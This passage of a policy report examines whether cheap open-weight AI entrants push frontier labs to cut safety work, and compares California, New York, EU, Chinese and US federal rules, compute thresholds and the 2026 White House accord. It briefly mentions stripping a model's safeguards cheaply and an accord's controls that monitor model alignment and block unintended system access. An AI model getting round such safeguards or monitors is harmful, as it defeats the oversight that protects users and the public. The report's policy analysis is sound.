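| Google DeepMind | C− | C | C |
| Meta | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | D | D− |
| Alibaba | Not rated | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F |
| Mistral | Not rated | Not rated | F |

The leaders' grades did not fall over the year as a whole, and the entrants did not steadily catch up. Small changes in the grades mean little. For example, OpenAI scored 2.28 in July 2026, just short of the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+. The editions are also not strictly comparable, because the experts choose their own weights and the institute added two indicators in 2026, one of them on military use. The index also leaves out Moonshot.

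In the grades for separate areas, the entrants are closest to the leaders on what customers can notice or compare, and furthest behind on work that customers rarely see. On current harms, which include standard safety benchmarks and user privacy, Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C−, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. On risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities, the two Chinese companies each got an F, while the three leading American companies each got a C+. The institute attributes Z.ai's rating largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the company's own initiative.

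The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding. But the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's pauses and the new precautions at Z.ai and Moonshot. OpenAI weakened its promises before it became more cautious about releases, so neither change reliably indicates the other.

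### Timing as evidence of cause

Dates can rule out a cause, but they are much less useful for choosing between causes that were present at the same time. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI and Google interpreted their safety rules loosely. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released major models that month, which suggests rivalry among the leaders. But Chinese models' share of American use on OpenRouter also passed 30% that month, so the timing is also consistent with pressure from cheaper entrants.

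Statements by the companies and their customers help a little more. The rivals they name are mostly other incumbents, as when OpenAI's users threatened to move to Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead", which describes leaders better than followers. But companies may not be frank about their motives, and an executive may prefer to blame a well-known rival rather than admit that cheap models are taking customers.

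The caution of late 2026 is evidence against a strong response effect, because it came when entrants were more competitive than ever, but entrants may still have had some effect. Suppose OpenAI used to test a model for four weeks, and the Hugging Face break-in would have led it to test for ten. If competition from entrants led it to stop at eight, outsiders would see testing time double, even though entrants had shortened it by two weeks. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI describes its pause as a competitive disadvantage, so it was at least weighing such losses.

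To measure the effect of cheap entrants on release decisions, researchers would need companies' original planned release dates, the number of days they spent on each test, and the internal messages in which managers argued about both. Companies rarely publish any of these. If a company shortened a test because of cheap entrants, its managers should have named those entrants in the messages.

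## Laws and agreements, and which developers they bind

Most of the precautions that OpenAI, Z.ai and Moonshot took in 2026 were voluntary. A law requiring the same precautions would remove the advantage of skipping them, but only if it bound entrants as well as incumbents. American regulators faced a similar problem with telephones twenty years ago.

### Emergency calls over the internet

In the early 2000s, many American households replaced their telephone line with a cheaper service that carried calls over the internet. Traditional telephone companies had to connect emergency calls to 911 to a local emergency centre, but the new companies were not required to. Their customers could use the service anywhere with broadband and choose an area code from the other end of the country, so it was hard to tell where a caller was. Some companies sent 911 calls to administrative lines that had no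 emergency staff. *Nuvio Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006), the D.C. Circuit ruling that upheld new 911 rules for internet phone companies, refers to several cases in which callers could not reach help.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had been reluctant to regulate the young internet phone industry, and acted only in May 2005, after people had come to harm. The FCC's *E911 Requirements for IP-Enabled Services* (2005) covered companies of any size whose internet service could both call ordinary telephones and receive calls from them. Each company had to send every 911 call to the right local centre, with the caller's number and registered address, by 28 November, 120 days after the order took effect. The FCC did not require companies to locate callers automatically, because that was not always possible, and it let them buy a solution from a specialist instead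 of building one.

Not all companies met the deadline. SunRocket had equipped 96% of its more than 50,000 customers, while Vonage had reached only 26% of its more than one million, according to CBS News' *Online Phone Co. On Hold*. Vonage said it could already send every caller's number and location and was waiting for competitors who controlled the 911 network. The FCC let companies keep their existing customers but expected them to stop accepting new ones wherever emergency calls did not get through, the Los Angeles Times (2005) reported. Vonage planned to keep signing up customers anyway, according to *Vonage Markets on Despite FCC E911 Order* (Mark, 2005).

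About a year later, more than 93% of Vonage's American lines had full emergency service, according to Light Reading's *Vonage America announced that over 93% of its US subscriber lines* (2006). Vonage had agreed on a technical solution with Verizon shortly before the FCC adopted the order, so its emergency service might have improved without the order. But the FCC had been openly considering such rules since 2004, and the agreement may have been a response to that prospect.

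The order therefore seems to have produced a catch-up effect without driving the largest entrant out of business. The FCC had strong leverage over these companies because they needed American numbers and a connection to the ordinary telephone network. The developer of an open-weight model needs nothing comparable from a regulator once people have downloaded the model.

### California, New York and the European Union

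California's SB 53 is the first American law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The law, formally the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a model materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

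Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and send summaries of their risk assessments to the state. Smaller developers of frontier models must still publish a report with each new model (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), but it can be much shorter. Large and small developers alike must tell the state about serious safety incidents.

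California Governor Gavin Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York largely copied it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. The version legislators first passed banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul's amendments removed the ban and brought the law close to California's, though New York requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours rather than 15 days.

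The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold and no minimum revenue. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, and the European Commission can also put models trained with fewer operations in this category. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that sets out one way to meet these duties. Developers who do not sign it must show that they comply by other means.

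| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations for the safety duties |
| Revenue | More than $500 million for the main duties | More than $500 million | No minimum |
| Open-weight models | No exemption | No exemption | Exempt from some paperwork, but not from the safety duties |
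| Foreign developers | No exemption | Covered if the model is used in New York | Covered if they offer the model in the EU |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | In force since August 2025; the Commission could impose fines from August 2026 |

An amendment in July 2026 postponed the EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but not its rules for general-purpose models. The American state laws are less secure because the White House (2026) has proposed a national framework that would override many state AI laws, though Congress had not enacted it by July.

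#### Do the thresholds catch the entrants?

A common estimate of the computation used in training is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) that are active for each token, times the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek-V3, on which the company built R1, has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

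That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. The entrants' newer models are larger, but companies seldom publish enough to repeat the calculation. A hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters and 50 trillion training tokens would need 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which would make it subject to the EU's safety duties but not to the American laws.

A threshold based on computation works least well for a company whose main achievement is reducing the computation it needs. Mixture-of-experts designs and distillation both do this, so a model can be nearly as capable at hacking as the leading models and still fall below the threshold. In Europe, the Commission can close this gap by using its power to add models, if officials test new open-weight models soon after release.

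The revenue threshold exempts more entrants, at least for a while. California counts the previous calendar year's revenue, and Z.ai's was running at only $74 million a year in January 2026. SB 53 therefore did not require the company to publish a framework when it released GLM-5.3 that summer, however much computation it had used. Its sales have since grown so fast that its 2026 revenue probably exceeds the $500 million threshold, which could bring it under the main duties in 2027. Alibaba and ByteDance are already far above the threshold, because the law counts the revenue of affiliated companies.

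A law that covers a foreign developer may still be difficult to enforce. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, but collecting it from a company with no staff or property in the United States would be hard. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the market. Such an order works on a company that sells access through its own servers or wants European business customers, but it has no effect on copies that people hold privately.

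The EU's law is also hard to apply to people who modify a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes over the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards reportedly costs about $1,200, far less than a third of what the model cost to train.

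### The promises these laws enforce

California's SB 53 requires large developers to write and publish a safety framework, comply with it, and avoid materially misleading statements about their compliance. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with fewer protections than its framework seemed to require. Because SB 53 made compliance with the framework a legal duty, the dispute over the framework's wording was a legal matter as well as a question of trust. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had broken the law.

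California's law lets each developer decide what to promise in its safety framework. It does not set a level of risk at which a developer must stop, or a minimum number of days for testing. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore replace its promise to pause with a plan, and OpenAI can keep its clause about careless competitors, because acting on that clause would comply with its framework. The law does make it riskier for a developer to break its framework quietly than to weaken it publicly.

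SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that a user could easily find elsewhere, but only if the other source is not a foundation model. This limits one kind of argument from marginal risk. A developer can cite a textbook containing the same information to show that its model adds no catastrophic risk, but it can't cite an open-weight model from DeepSeek.

The European rules go further, because they require developers to assess and reduce systemic risks regardless of their own policies. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter also agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This commitment is close to the strictest one made at Seoul, but a regulator oversees it, although each company still proposes what counts as acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral were among the first signatories.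 Meta refused to sign, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and no Chinese company was on the Commission's list of signatories in August 2025.

The penalties also differ greatly. Anthropic has annualised revenue of $65 billion, so it takes in the equivalent of California's maximum fine for a single violation in about eight minutes. A fine of three percent of its revenue would be almost $2 billion. In the reputation model's terms, the California law raises the chance that outsiders discover a cut in safety work more than it raises what the company would lose. Publishing frameworks and protecting employees who report problems both make discovery more likely.

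### China's own priorities

China regulates its AI entrants, but mostly for other risks. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to keep illegal content out of their models' answers and uphold "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before they launch.

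A 2024 technical standard for the assessment lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, false information and violations of privacy. Developers keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from it. They also need 500 questions that the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of a sample from those. The second requirement stops a developer from passing by making its model refuse everything.

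A Chinese government-backed framework from September 2025 covers catastrophic risks, including misuse in weapons development, loss of human control and the dangers of open models, but it is guidance rather than law. A Chinese developer can therefore release a model that helps with hacking without breaking China's binding rules.

The 2023 rules also do not apply to services that are unavailable to the public in mainland China, so they give little protection to an American company that downloads a Chinese model, or to anyone a user of the model attacks. China's draft export controls on AI hacking tools, from October 2026, might close part of that gap if the final version treats publishing a model's weights as an export.

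### Voluntary testing in the United States

The US federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. In May 2026 it announced agreements with several leading developers that gave CAISI access to their models before release, according to the accounting firm EY. On 2 June President Trump ordered officials to write a framework for pre-release reviews within 60 days. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that companies may submit a model up to 30 days before its release, but that the order explicitly states this is not a licensing requirement.

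The government discussed the framework with companies on 4 August and kept it secret. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk. Nolan's source said neither "state-of-the-art" nor the risk was clearly defined. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, including those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot that worried Washington most.

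American incumbents can't easily refuse the reviews, even though participation is formally voluntary. In June the government had used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market until the company strengthened their security, and a developer that refused a review would have to expect similar treatment. The government has no comparable power over a Chinese company that publishes its weights.

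If a government review delayed a finished model by the full 30 days, it would also use up a third to a half of the incumbents' lead over the best open-weight model. That lead was two to three months in November 2026, by Raschka's measure. Companies can shorten the delay by doing other work during the review, but the government reportedly wants models that are almost ready to launch and may restrict employees' access to them in the meantime. An incumbent that loses part of its lead this way has a reason to spend less time on its own tests.

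#### The White House accord

Six American companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. The title uses President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. The accord calls for four layers of control over frontier models, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

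- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons, and that stop it from entering other systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them.

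Outside audits would make it harder for a company to cut safety work unnoticed. In Gan's race model, an agreement with effective audits reduces the chance of catastrophe even though the labs speed up. But the four layers only check whether a company's controls work. They don't check whether those controls are strict enough, or set a level of risk at which a company must stop.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". According to the accord's text, it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

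None of the Chinese entrants signed the accord. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported days later that the president had rejected calls to cooperate with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with President Xi. The accord therefore covers most of the leading American developers but does not bind their cheapest competitors. It could still help against rivalry among the leaders, which the evidence on release dates points to more often than competition from cheaper entrants.

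### Shared limits on ability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a more ambitious agreement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They would measure ability by perplexity, an idea from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

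Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had shown that their safeguards were good enough. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and better models have lower scores. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 in 8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options.

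Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Limiting perplexity would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and being rewarded for success. This training can make a model much better at writing software or attacking a network without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

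If the leaders stopped at a limit and the entrants kept their present pace, the best open-weight model would reach the same ability in about three months. The leaders would then have to either wait with no lead or raise the limit early. Persuading an entrant to agree to a limit would be harder than verifying that it kept to one, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can calculate its perplexity. With closed models, outsiders usually have to trust the developer's figures.

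### Do safety rules protect the incumbents?

Some critics think incumbents support regulation because it would hurt their cheaper rivals. Sacks and others call this regulatory capture, in which an industry's largest companies shape rules in their own favour. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that the two rivals both warn policymakers about powerful open-weight models and would benefit from closer scrutiny of them.

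Critics who say safety laws favor incumbents have a good case. Fixed safety costs are a far greater burden for entrants than for incumbents, and an open-weight developer could not meet some duties however much it spent. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that open-weight models are harder to keep safe because the developer cannot revoke access or update the safeguards. A law requiring developers to be able to do both would sound neutral but would eliminate Anthropic's open-weight competitors.

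Restrictions could also spread beyond the models that prompted them. Advocates of open models told Axios that treating distillation as theft might lead to limits on models whose developers had copied nothing. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher who advised the Biden White House, said that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem" for research. Incumbents can also gain from regulation without a formal ban. Small developers told Nolan that being left out of the federal testing framework could hurt them, because customers might prefer models that appeared to have the government's approval. Only a handful of companies were present when officials presented the framework.

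Privacy law offers some evidence that regulation can shift business toward large firms. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) followed more than 27,000 websites as the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites were using 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for their European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained share. The overall effect faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

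The telephone order is weaker evidence for the other side. SunRocket, which had about a twentieth of Vonage's customers, did far better at meeting the deadline, partly because small companies could buy a ready-made service. Specialist testing firms could reduce costs for small AI developers in the same way. But Vonage's complaint about the 911 network supports the critics, because the company's ability to comply depended on its competitors.

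The incumbents say they want common rules, not an end to open models. OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that advances in Chinese models "are not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework that would let the government evaluate new models quickly. OpenAI has released open-weight models, though it has not explained how the framework would treat them. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how strict the rules should be. Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months and let the state sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements. Anthropic would also have had to pay for the tests, which suggests a motive beyond burdening others, though it could afford them more easily than most developers.

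The rules adopted so far fit the theory of capture poorly because, if anything, they put most of the obligations on incumbents rather than entrants. California and New York exempt small companies from their main duties, and the federal testing framework reportedly omits open-weight models. The theory is more useful as a warning about the next round of laws, since incumbents will have a stronger complaint about unequal treatment as entrants grow.

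A rule that serves a company's commercial interest may still address a real danger. UK AISI, which sells no models, found that trained refusals barely hindered its hacking tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Legislators can address both the danger and the concern about commercial motives by choosing duties that open-weight developers can meet. Z.ai gave security partners early access to GLM-5.3, and Moonshot removed hacking material before training Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a law could require testing, staged access or data filtering without banning the release of weights. A duty to withdraw a dangerous model from every user would in practice ban releasing weights, because no open-weight developer could comply.
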